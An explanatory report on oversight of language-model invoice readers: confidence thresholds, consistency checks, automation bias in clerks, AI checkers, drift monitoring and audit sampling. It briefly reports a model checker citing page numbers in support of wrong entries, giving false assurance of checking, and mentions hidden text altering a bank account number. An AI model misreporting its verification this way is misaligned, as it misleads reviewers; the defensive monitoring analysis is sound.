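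With errors limited to 10%, the full system approved 49% of fields on real invoices, 72% on synthetic invoices and 71% on advertising forms. The language models' own confidence scores allowed at most 7% of fields to be approved. With errors limited to 5%, which is still high for payments, the full system's shares fell to 28%, 68% and 41%. Clerks would still have to check most fields on real invoices.

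A new supplier can break the exchangeability assumption, because its invoices differ from those the firm used to set the threshold. Suppose approved fields have a 1% error rate for existing suppliers and 30% for a new one. If the new supplier provides 10% of approved fields, the overall error rate rises to 3.9%, and the guarantee no longer applies. Jin and colleagues took their verified fields and test fields from the same collections, so their results don't show how well the system would perform after such a change. The firm could keep a new supplier's invoices out of automatic approval until it has verified enough of them, or pool scores over many documents to detect a change in its incoming invoices overall.

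### Arithmetic and format checks

Some errors contradict other information on the page, so a firm can find them without measuring how unfamiliar an invoice is. It can check that the line items add up to the subtotal, that the subtotal and tax add up to the total, and that each date is a real calendar date. These rules don't come from training examples, so they apply to a new supplier's invoices as well as to familiar ones.

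In the earlier example, the reader returned a subtotal of €1,000 as the total of an invoice for €1,210. If it also returned the subtotal and the tax of €210 correctly, the check would catch the error, because €1,000 + €210 is not €1,000. If it returned only the total, the check would have nothing to compare it with.

International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a built-in check. The software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A becomes 10, B becomes 11 and so on) and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. Changing any single digit changes the remainder, so the check always catches one misread digit. It can't catch a valid IBAN that belongs to someone else, such as the customer's account number printed elsewhere on the page.

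Checking that a value appears in the OCR text can catch invented values, but it misses the many wrong values that appear on the page. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B correctly extracted 51.7% of fields on real invoices, while 85.4% of its values appeared in the OCR text. So at least a third of its values were on the page but wrong, perhaps because they belonged to another field.

Format and arithmetic rules added little to the OCBC system's predictions. Most wrong values had a valid format, and the test documents contained no identifiers with built-in checks. Jin and colleagues expect the rules to be more useful on documents that contain these identifiers, such as trade orders with IBANs.

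The rules also need to allow small differences. If a supplier rounds the tax on each line and the firm's software rounds it once on the subtotal, the totals may differ by a few cents on a correct invoice. But a missing amount should count as a failed check. The document parser that El Hachem and colleagues tested left out most of the text on pages with an unfamiliar structure, so a rule that applies only when every amount is present would often skip the documents that most need checking.

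## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

People catch some of an AI system's errors, but in experiments they also accept wrong answers they would have avoided on their own. Results vary with the task, the reviewers' expertise and how the organisation sets up the work. Few experiments separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so much of the evidence about new invoice layouts has to come from other tasks.

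### Three jobs for a reviewer

When a firm promises "human review" of its invoice-reading software, it may mean that a clerk approves every invoice before payment, that a clerk reviews only the invoices the software flags, or that a supervisor oversees the whole system and can stop it. To catch an error on an unfamiliar invoice, a reviewer needs the original page, enough time, skill and authority, and also a reason to doubt the output.

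A clerk who approves every invoice may be able to catch the reader's errors but have no reason to suspect them. If the reader gets 98% of familiar invoices right, the clerk approves 49 correct ones for each wrong one. A new supplier's invoice may also look ordinary. If the reader returns the subtotal as the total, as in the earlier example, a clerk who glances at the page to confirm the figure will find it printed there.

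A clerk who reviews only the invoices that software flags has a reason to doubt each one and more time to check it, but never sees the errors the software missed. If the software flags 60% of errors and the clerk corrects 80% of those, the firm corrects only 48% of all errors. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a system that extracts results from clinical trial papers and flags values with low or medium confidence. Reviewing only these values, typically no more than 10% of the total, saves a lot of work if the high-confidence values are right.

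A supervisor seldom looks at individual pages but might notice that clerks keep correcting one supplier's totals. The supervisor could then stop automatic payments to that supplier, though some wrong payments will already have gone out. To do this, the supervisor needs error counts for each supplier, the authority to stop the system, and clerks who can enter the invoices by hand.

### How people respond to wrong suggestions

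*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error caused by automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by accepting a subtotal as the total. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem the system did not point out, such as an unread second page.

One large experiment used a task very similar to invoice review. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check carbon dioxide figures taken from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten suggested values, presented as the work of an AI system. The researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong and varied whether the first three were right or wrong, whether correcting a value took extra work, and whether people could earn a bonus for accuracy.

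When participants had to supply a correction for each error they reported, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values. Bonuses had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, measured a week earlier. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who favoured automation.

These results matter for the design of invoice software, which encourages reviewers to accept a value if accepting takes one click and correcting takes typing and an explanation. However, the participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and an experienced accounts clerk might do better.

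Misleading AI predictions can also make experts less accurate. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested 259 clinicians from nine American states on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinician read the history, test results and chest X-ray, then decided whether to give each of three treatments. When the AI model's prediction was likely to mislead, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the prediction.

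For another group of clinicians, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced these predictions. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they more often failed to give a needed treatment, particularly if they had not used AI in their practice. They had all confirmed beforehand that they could infer nothing about the patient from a missing prediction. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so a real system, which would not have them, would probably help less.

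Similarly, a clerk might see an empty discount field and assume that the invoice has no discount. A firm could reduce this risk by making the clerk type a value or confirm that the page doesn't contain one.

Some experiments found little or no automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice that sometimes contradicted it, and could then change their answer. Automation bias rates in the two groups were 9.0% and 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, unlike a clerk checking a pre-filled form, and the measure left out errors of omission. *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and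 Steyvers, found no automation bias among people who classified unclear pictures with AI help.

Differences between participants may explain some of this disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Studies of experts working in their own field found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. An accounts clerk is more like those experts, although the results for clinicians show that expertise does not fully protect against bias.

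### Reviewing familiar and unfamiliar cases

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested whether people improve on AI's results more when cases are unlike its training data, where AI is weaker. The study used three tasks, with 1,296 online workers for each. In the first, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. In the third, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five.

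The researchers created unfamiliar cases by leaving one kind of example out of training. The models for the first two tasks learned only from defendants aged at least 25 or 26, so younger defendants were unfamiliar. The model for the third learned only from biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were unfamiliar. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. These are the percentages that people and AI got right when working separately:

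| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking terms of release | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Committing another crime | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

On familiar cases, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, where they roughly matched the AI in the two tasks about defendants but did clearly worse in the one about professions.

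In the task about terms of release, people agreed with wrong predictions less often when the defendants were unfamiliar. The task about new crimes showed a weaker form of the same pattern. In the task about professions, unfamiliarity generally made no difference, and Liu and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the AI because the short biographies told them too little. A firm therefore can't assume that reviewers will be more careful with unfamiliar cases.

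Invoice review differs from these tasks because a clerk can check the total on the page, whereas nobody can look up whether a defendant will commit a crime. A clerk who reads the page should do much better than these participants, as long as something prompts the clerk to read it.

The way clerks get to know a system may make such a prompt less likely. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Lu and Yin (2021) found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that people without information on a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them. Clerks usually start with invoices from the firm's existing suppliers, and they and the software nearly always agree on these. They may therefore have had months to build trust in the software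 before a new supplier's invoice arrives.

A broader review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI.

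Comparing the combined result with the better of the clerk or the software alone is a demanding test. If a clerk working alone gets 99% of a new supplier's invoices right and the software gets 60%, a combined result of 85% is worse than the clerk alone but far better than the software alone. The findings still suggest that clerks should spend their time where they read better than the software, which is more likely to be on new layouts than on old ones.

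People and AI can also complement each other when they answer separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made systematically different errors. Pooling separate diagnoses differs from asking a doctor to approve a diagnosis already on the screen.

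### Why an average catch rate misleads

The following figures are invented to illustrate the problem. An invoice reader makes 400 errors in a year, half of them on unfamiliar formats. Clerks catch 70% of the errors on familiar formats and 30% of those on unfamiliar ones:

| Format | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Unfamiliar | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| All | 400 | 200 | 200 |

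If the firm measured the catch rate only on invoices from existing suppliers, it would find a rate of 70% and expect clerks to miss 120 of the 400 errors. They actually miss 200. The average catch rate, 50%, doesn't describe either kind of invoice, and it changes with the mix. If 300 of the 400 errors were on unfamiliar formats, clerks would miss 240 and the average would fall to 40%, even though their catch rate on each kind of invoice hadn't changed.

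The errors that clerks miss may also be the most expensive, because a clerk who accepts the subtotal on a supplier's first invoice is likely to accept the one on the next. If 100 of the 140 missed errors each understate a payment by €210, the firm underpays its suppliers by €21,000.

A low catch rate on unfamiliar invoices is not a reason to stop checking them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tests AI reviewers, works out when a full check is worthwhile. Nine look-ups of three minutes each take 27 minutes, and an error that gets through costs ten hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every line therefore pays if more than 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. For clerks who miss some errors, the rule becomes:

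error rate × share caught × cost of an error > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs €0.50 of a clerk's time. If 2% of familiar invoices are wrong and the clerk catches 70% of the errors, checking pays when the average error costs more than about €36. If 40% of unfamiliar invoices are wrong and the clerk catches 30% of the errors, checking pays when the average error costs more than about €4. The threshold is lower for unfamiliar invoices because the clerk catches more errors per invoice checked, despite catching a smaller share of them.

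A firm can also limit the cost of review by checking some fields more closely than others. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, discusses a test in which eight language models took less than an hour in total to extract data from thousands of studies, a task estimated to take a person at least 6,500 hours. The models' accuracy was high for some variables and low for others, so reviewers could concentrate on the variables that models extract badly.

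*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) examined about 7,000 AI checks of fields in 200 applications. On average, 76% required no human intervention, either because the check was correct or because its mistake was obvious, such as a misplaced digit. An organisation can save reviewers' time for the remaining checks if it can identify them.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

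*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and related documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made by machines alone, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that they all assume people can reliably oversee algorithms, and that nearly all the evidence is against this.

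Green argues that human oversight doesn't dependably correct errors, because people follow wrong recommendations and override correct ones. By this argument, a rule that requires oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to use, and moves the blame for its errors from the leaders who chose it to the staff who operate it. In one of Green's examples, London police using live facial recognition judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

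Green also finds a contradiction in the rules. Governments adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than people, but then ask people to judge the quality of those predictions, which can be harder than making them.

The objection is strongest for predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. It is weaker for documents, because a clerk can compare a total with the page in seconds. But Beck and colleagues found that people still accept wrong values when the source is available. Green also mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and says it is an open question how far better design could improve oversight.

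The argument's point about blame applies almost unchanged to invoices. A firm might make its clerks responsible for verifying outputs, as the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* suggests for users, but give them only 20 seconds per invoice and no warning about new layouts. The firm could then blame the clerks for mistakes, but they would catch few extra errors.

Green would require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before the use begins. Public approval makes little sense for a private accounts department, but requiring evidence still does. A firm can measure how many errors its clerks catch before it relies on them.

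### Designs that help reviewers

One promising method is to have people give their own answer before they see the AI's. Both Green and *Trusting the Tool* cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. A clerk could type in the total from the page, and the software could then show any difference from the reader's total.

Suppose 200 invoices arrive from new suppliers and the reader gets 80 of the totals wrong. If clerks see the reader's totals and catch 30% of the errors, 56 remain. If clerks instead type each total without seeing the reader's, and get 2% wrong, both totals would be wrong on only about two invoices, assuming independent errors. Comparing the totals would miss those errors only if the clerk and the reader gave the same wrong figure. Typing all 200 totals at 20 seconds each takes just over an hour. The firm could limit this check to the total and bank account number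 on a new supplier's first invoices.

A second clerk gives less protection if both clerks see the reader's answer. Beck and colleagues note that agreement between reviewers can overstate accuracy when the same suggestion has influenced them all.

Showing the source beside the extracted value makes checking easier. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An image of the page beside the form, with the relevant area highlighted, meets that condition. The clerk should still be able to see the rest of the page, because a small crop containing only "€1,000" will match the extracted value even if that figure is the subtotal.

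Source references can also be wrong. *TASCopilot* (2026) describes an assistant for physicists that extracts facts from scientific papers and stores the source passage for each one. People who checked a sample found 41 facts with defective citations.

More elaborate explanations may please users without helping them. Liu and colleagues let some participants change details of a case and watch how the prediction changed. In the two tasks about defendants, these participants were more likely to find the explanations useful than those given fixed ones, but they agreed with wrong predictions just as often. A firm should therefore judge a review screen by the errors clerks catch with it rather than by how much they like it.

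Corrections should take as little effort as possible. Green's list of practices that deserve testing includes requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that such requirements could discourage clerks from correcting real errors. If the firm wants reasons for its records, it could ask for them on a sample of both accepted and corrected values.

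To measure how well review works, the firm can add known errors to the clerks' normal work, count how many they catch, and remove the rest before payment. It needs separate results for familiar and unfamiliar formats. The errors must resemble real ones, such as a subtotal in the total field, because a total of "XXXX" is too easy to catch. If clerks catch 15 of 50 planted errors on unfamiliar formats, the true catch rate is probably between 18% and 45%, which is imprecise but enough to rule out 70%.

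*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) measures how often AI misleads people who would otherwise have been right, which planted errors don't show. Participants assess 20 tissue slides alone and then with AI help, and the researchers count the correct assessments that become wrong after a wrong prediction. A firm could do the same with 20 invoices from new suppliers.

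Green reports that training reduces some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it, even when people have explicit instructions to verify the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy. General advice that "AI can make mistakes" gives a clerk little to act on, but an on-screen notice that the system mistook the subtotal for the total on both earlier invoices from the same supplier gives the clerk a specific reason to check the tax line.

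### A second AI model as reviewer

A firm might use a second AI model to check the first, since it costs less than a clerk and doesn't get tired. *Counting the Bandages* tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of AI drafts that contained planted errors. It caught 32% of the errors with one look-up, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. But a model that checks an unfamiliar invoice has to read the same difficult page as the first model, so it can check every line and still misread the total.

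Checkers did worse in other tests. In *TASCopilot*, the model that had extracted the facts also judged whether the stored passage supported each value. It flagged 32 of 69 wrong values and 30 of 224 correct ones, so about half of its warnings were right, and it missed more than half of the errors. The developers treat the warnings as a guide to what people should look at first.

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) put errors into a table of data from research papers and asked a language model to find them. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped with other cells, and cited page numbers to support the wrong entries. A clerk who saw those page numbers could easily take them as proof that the model had checked the source.

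Using a different company's model may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, but also when both were accurate overall. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common.

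*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. For human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If k forecasters are equally accurate, have no shared bias and have errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts changes the typical error by this factor:

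√((1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k)

Averaging three independent forecasts reduces the typical error by 42%. The reduction is 32% for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, and only 8% for three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77.

Forecasting is very different from reading invoices, so two models may share fewer errors on documents. Disagreement between models was a useful warning in the OCBC system described earlier, but agreement is much weaker evidence that a value is right, especially on a new layout that both models misread in the same way. Suppose the second model returns the same wrong figure for 60% of the 80 misread totals. A clerk who reviews only disagreements will see 32 of the errors and miss the 48 that appear confirmed.

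## Does monitoring find the decline in time?

Regular checks can reveal a large fall in overall accuracy within weeks, but a fault that affects only one supplier's invoices can go unnoticed for months, especially if the firm checks only a random sample. How quickly the firm finds a problem also depends on what it measures. It can track the documents that arrive, the values the invoice reader returns, or how often those values match verified correct answers (ground truth). Only the last of these measures accuracy directly, and it costs the most.

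### Changes in the incoming documents

Drift tests compare recent inputs with a reference sample from a period when the system worked well, so they don't need correct answers. They assess a whole batch of documents, unlike the OOD detectors described earlier, which assess one page at a time.

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI). For each group of documents, it compares the share in the reference period, e, with the recent share, a:

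PSI = sum over groups of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Suppose 70% of the firm's invoices used to arrive as PDFs, 25% as scans and 5% as phone photographs. Now the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%. The PDFs add −0.10 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.70), or 0.015, the scans add nothing, and the photographs add 0.10 × ln(3), or 0.110. The PSI is therefore about 0.125. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, one from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and one above 0.25 means a major change.

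The PSI rises very little when a rare group becomes more common. If pages with an unusual layout go from 1% to 2% of the post, the PSI is only 0.007, even if the reader gets every one of them wrong.

A two-sample test checks whether two samples differ by more than chance would explain. For a number such as words per page, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the samples' cumulative shares. If 40% of the reference pages and 50% of recent pages have fewer than 200 words, and the gap is no larger at any other word count, the result is 0.10. At the usual 5% significance level, the test flags a gap above about 0.19 with 100 pages in each sample, 0.09 with 500 and 0.009 with 50,000. The firm would therefore miss this change with 100 pages per sample, and with 50,000 it would get alarms over changes that hardly matter.

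None of these calculations involves the reader's accuracy. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests on single input features can therefore cause false alarms and needless retraining. Conversely, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found, using chest X-rays from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, that steady performance is not a good sign that the inputs have stayed the same.

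Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for shifts that could harm a model's performance. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They compared the model's output probabilities for older and newer patients instead of testing each of the 91 input features. The method found no shift when two hospitals upgraded a blood test for heart damage, but it did find shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. The model then became worse at ranking patients with respiratory diseases by risk.

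The length of the comparison period also mattered. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared patients from before and during the pandemic as two large groups. When they used a rolling 14-day window, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. A firm that compares whole years of invoices could similarly miss a month in which a new supplier's layout caused trouble.

### Changes in outputs and corrections

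The firm can also track the share of blank fields, the average total for each supplier and the number of values that clerks correct. A control chart plots such a figure over time, with limits around its usual level, often three standard deviations on either side.

Suppose the reader processes 1,000 invoices a week and clerks usually correct 14 of them. If corrections are independent, the upper limit is about 25. A new supplier starts sending 12 invoices a week. The reader gets all of them wrong, but clerks correct only four. The weekly total rises to about 18, well within the limits. On a chart for that supplier alone, four corrections in 12 invoices would stand out, because the chance of four or more at the usual rate is less than one in 50,000. Correction counts can reveal a fault even when clerks miss most of the errors, provided the firm separates the counts by supplier.

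A fall in corrections is harder to interpret, because the reader may have improved or the clerks may have stopped looking closely. Planting known errors, as described earlier, can help show which happened.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that runs 17 of its own algorithms on medical images. The group began monitoring them in earnest in 2024. Staff receive a weekly count of each algorithm's runs, and for two algorithms the count dropped to zero. One had stopped receiving images because somebody had changed the text description that the routing software used to select them. Before the group had these counts, radiologists often had to report missing results.

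Another fault took longer to find. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck repeatedly failed to produce output. Staff reported the failures one at a time, and each looked unique. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%. The team didn't compare failures by scanner until the annual review, when it found that many came from a new type of CT scanner. The large images and thin slices this scanner often produced were the cause, rather than the scanner itself. Grouping the reports by scanner from the start would probably have shown the pattern earlier.

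These failures were visible because the algorithm returned nothing. If an invoice reader returns the subtotal as the total, the output still looks complete, so the firm also needs to check some values against the original invoices.

### How many documents to check

Suppose one format makes up 1% of the firm's documents and the reader always gets it wrong. The chance that a random check of n documents includes at least one is:

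1 − 0.99ⁿ

A sample of 100 documents has a 63% chance of including at least one in this format. The firm needs to check about 300 to raise that chance to 95%, and even then the clerk may not see the pattern from one error. If the reader gets 98% of other documents right, the clerk would find on average three errors from this format and six ordinary ones in a sample of 300. For a 95% chance of including at least two documents in the format, the firm needs to check about 470.

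Measuring a fall in overall accuracy requires larger samples. To compare accuracy p₁ before the change with p₂ after it, the number of documents needed in each sample is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In the sample-size formula, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 98% to 96% takes about 1,140 verified documents in each sample, while detecting a fall from 98% to 88% takes about 100 in each. If the firm already knows its earlier accuracy very precisely, it needs about 480 new documents to detect the fall to 96%.

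A firm that receives 5,000 invoices a month and checks 5% of them verifies 250 a month, so it would take about four and a half months to collect 1,140. Finding the format in the example by tracking overall accuracy would take even longer. The format lowers overall accuracy by only one percentage point, and detecting a drop that small would take almost 4,000 documents in each sample.

Sampling by supplier finds the fault much sooner. Suppose the 5,000 invoices come from 100 suppliers, and the one with the misread format sends 50. A random check of 100 invoices includes none of that supplier's invoices in about 37% of months. Checking one invoice from each supplier takes the same number of checks and always includes one of them. If the reader gets only 40% of that supplier's invoices wrong and the errors are independent, one check has a 40% chance of finding an error, three have a 78% chance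 and five have a 92% chance. So it makes sense to check several of a new supplier's first invoices and fewer from suppliers with a good record.

The firm needs to weight this kind of sample by each group's share of invoices before using it to estimate overall accuracy. Suppose large suppliers send 80% of invoices and small suppliers send 20%, and the reader gets 98% of the large suppliers' invoices right and 90% of the small suppliers'. Overall accuracy is 96.4%, but an unweighted sample with equal numbers from both groups would give 94%.

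Totals that a clerk has only approved are not good enough as ground truth, because they include the errors the clerk missed. Clerks should read audited invoices without seeing the values the invoice reader extracted.

Removing people from routine work makes planned audits more important. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a paper on proposals in the United Kingdom, notes that hospitals cannot compare AI reports with radiologists' reports if no radiologist reads the image. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that AI calls normal. Waiting for staff to report harm is unlikely to be enough, because they seldom report problems with medical devices.

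### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Some methods are meant to avoid these checks by estimating accuracy on new documents whose right answers nobody has verified. One of the simplest is importance weighting. Suppose scans made up 20% of the firm's verified documents but make up 60% of this month's post. The firm counts each verified scan three times and each verified PDF half a time. If the reader gets 90% of scans and 99% of PDFs right, its estimated accuracy falls from 97.2% to 93.6%.

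Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called Average Thresholded Confidence. It uses a model's confidence in two steps:

1. Take verified documents and find a threshold such that the share with lower confidence equals the share the model got wrong.
2. Take the new documents and use the share below the same threshold as the estimated error rate.

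If the reader gets 20 of 1,000 verified invoices wrong, the firm sets the threshold so that 20 invoices, not necessarily the same ones, fall below it. If 60 of next month's 1,000 invoices fall below the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 94%. In tests on images and text with several kinds of shift, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

The method fails if the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the invoice reader returns the subtotal as the total on all 50 of a new supplier's invoices, with its usual high confidence. None of the confidence scores falls below the threshold, so the estimate does not change.

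Garg and colleagues proved that every method of this kind depends on assumptions about how the data have shifted. Even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and of the new inputs, nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs unless the assumptions determine the shifted p(y|x), the probability that each answer is right for a given input.

The earlier example of invoices and credit notes shows why. Suppose 2% of the post is credit notes, and half of all credit notes and a tenth of invoices are smudged. Smudged pages then make up about 11% of the post, and software that labels them all "invoice" is right on about 91% of them. Now suppose the smudged share rises to 18%. If a faulty scanner has smudged more pages of both kinds in the same proportion, the software is still right on about 91% of smudged pages. If a product recall has raised credit notes to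 20% of the post, it is right on only 44%. The smudged share is 18% in both cases, so you can't tell from the pages alone which has happened.

Importance weighting usually assumes that p(y|x) is unchanged and that the verified data already includes the kinds of inputs now arriving. A new template breaks the second assumption because there are no verified examples of it to give more weight. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers have studied performance estimation mainly under strong assumptions about the source of the change. The paper considers cases where the population and the quality of the data change together, as when a new supplier also sends poor scans.

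Newer methods improve the estimates but don't remove this limit. Li and Kamnitsas (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct a model's confidence separately for each category, because a single correction works badly when some categories are rare. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models to raise an alarm only when a shift is likely to reduce accuracy. Their method raised few false alarms when shifts were harmless, including in tests on hospital data. But *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement scores can rise even when predictions are consistently wrong, as would happen if several models returned the same subtotal.

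Such an estimate can help the firm decide when to do an extra audit, but it can't replace the audit for a supplier whose invoices nobody has checked.

### The Epic sepsis model

The choice of ground truth made a large difference in one medical case. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American health software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

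In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Its AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they chose, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

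The difference may be due more to how sepsis was defined and which scores were counted than to unfamiliar patients. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and defined its onset as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after the clinician had acted. A hospital that monitored the model against Epic's definition might therefore have seen nothing wrong. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a related concern from later research, that some of the model's input data may have reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

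Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold and without the tuning that hospitals should do first, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but more missed cases. It could not have raised the AUC, which covers all thresholds.

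The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the mix of patients in hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Alerts per day rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. After nurses complained, Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Some of the rise may have been justified, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the alert counts could show that something had changed but not whether the model had got worse.

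*AI Gone Astray* (2022) suggests that slower changes can also reduce a model's performance. Its researchers built a sepsis model with the inputs Epic used and tested it on a decade of public hospital data. The model's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525. It was a different type of model from Epic's, so the result doesn't show that Epic's product declined by as much.

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan validation appeared, and released it in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company also adopted an international definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, after each system had adjusted it to its own past patients. Its AUC was 0.82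 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis.

In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version. Users can keep running a version for years after a published finding that it performs poorly.

### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the March 2026 NIST report also known as AI 800-4, helps explain why organisations find this difficult. Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the largest had 157 participants. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the comments and extracts into six categories of monitoring. The last column below applies each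 to the invoice reader:

| Category | NIST's question | Example for the invoice reader |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Accuracy for each supplier |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Pages that time out or never reach the reader |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether clerks notice and correct errors |
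| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Hidden text that changes a bank account number |
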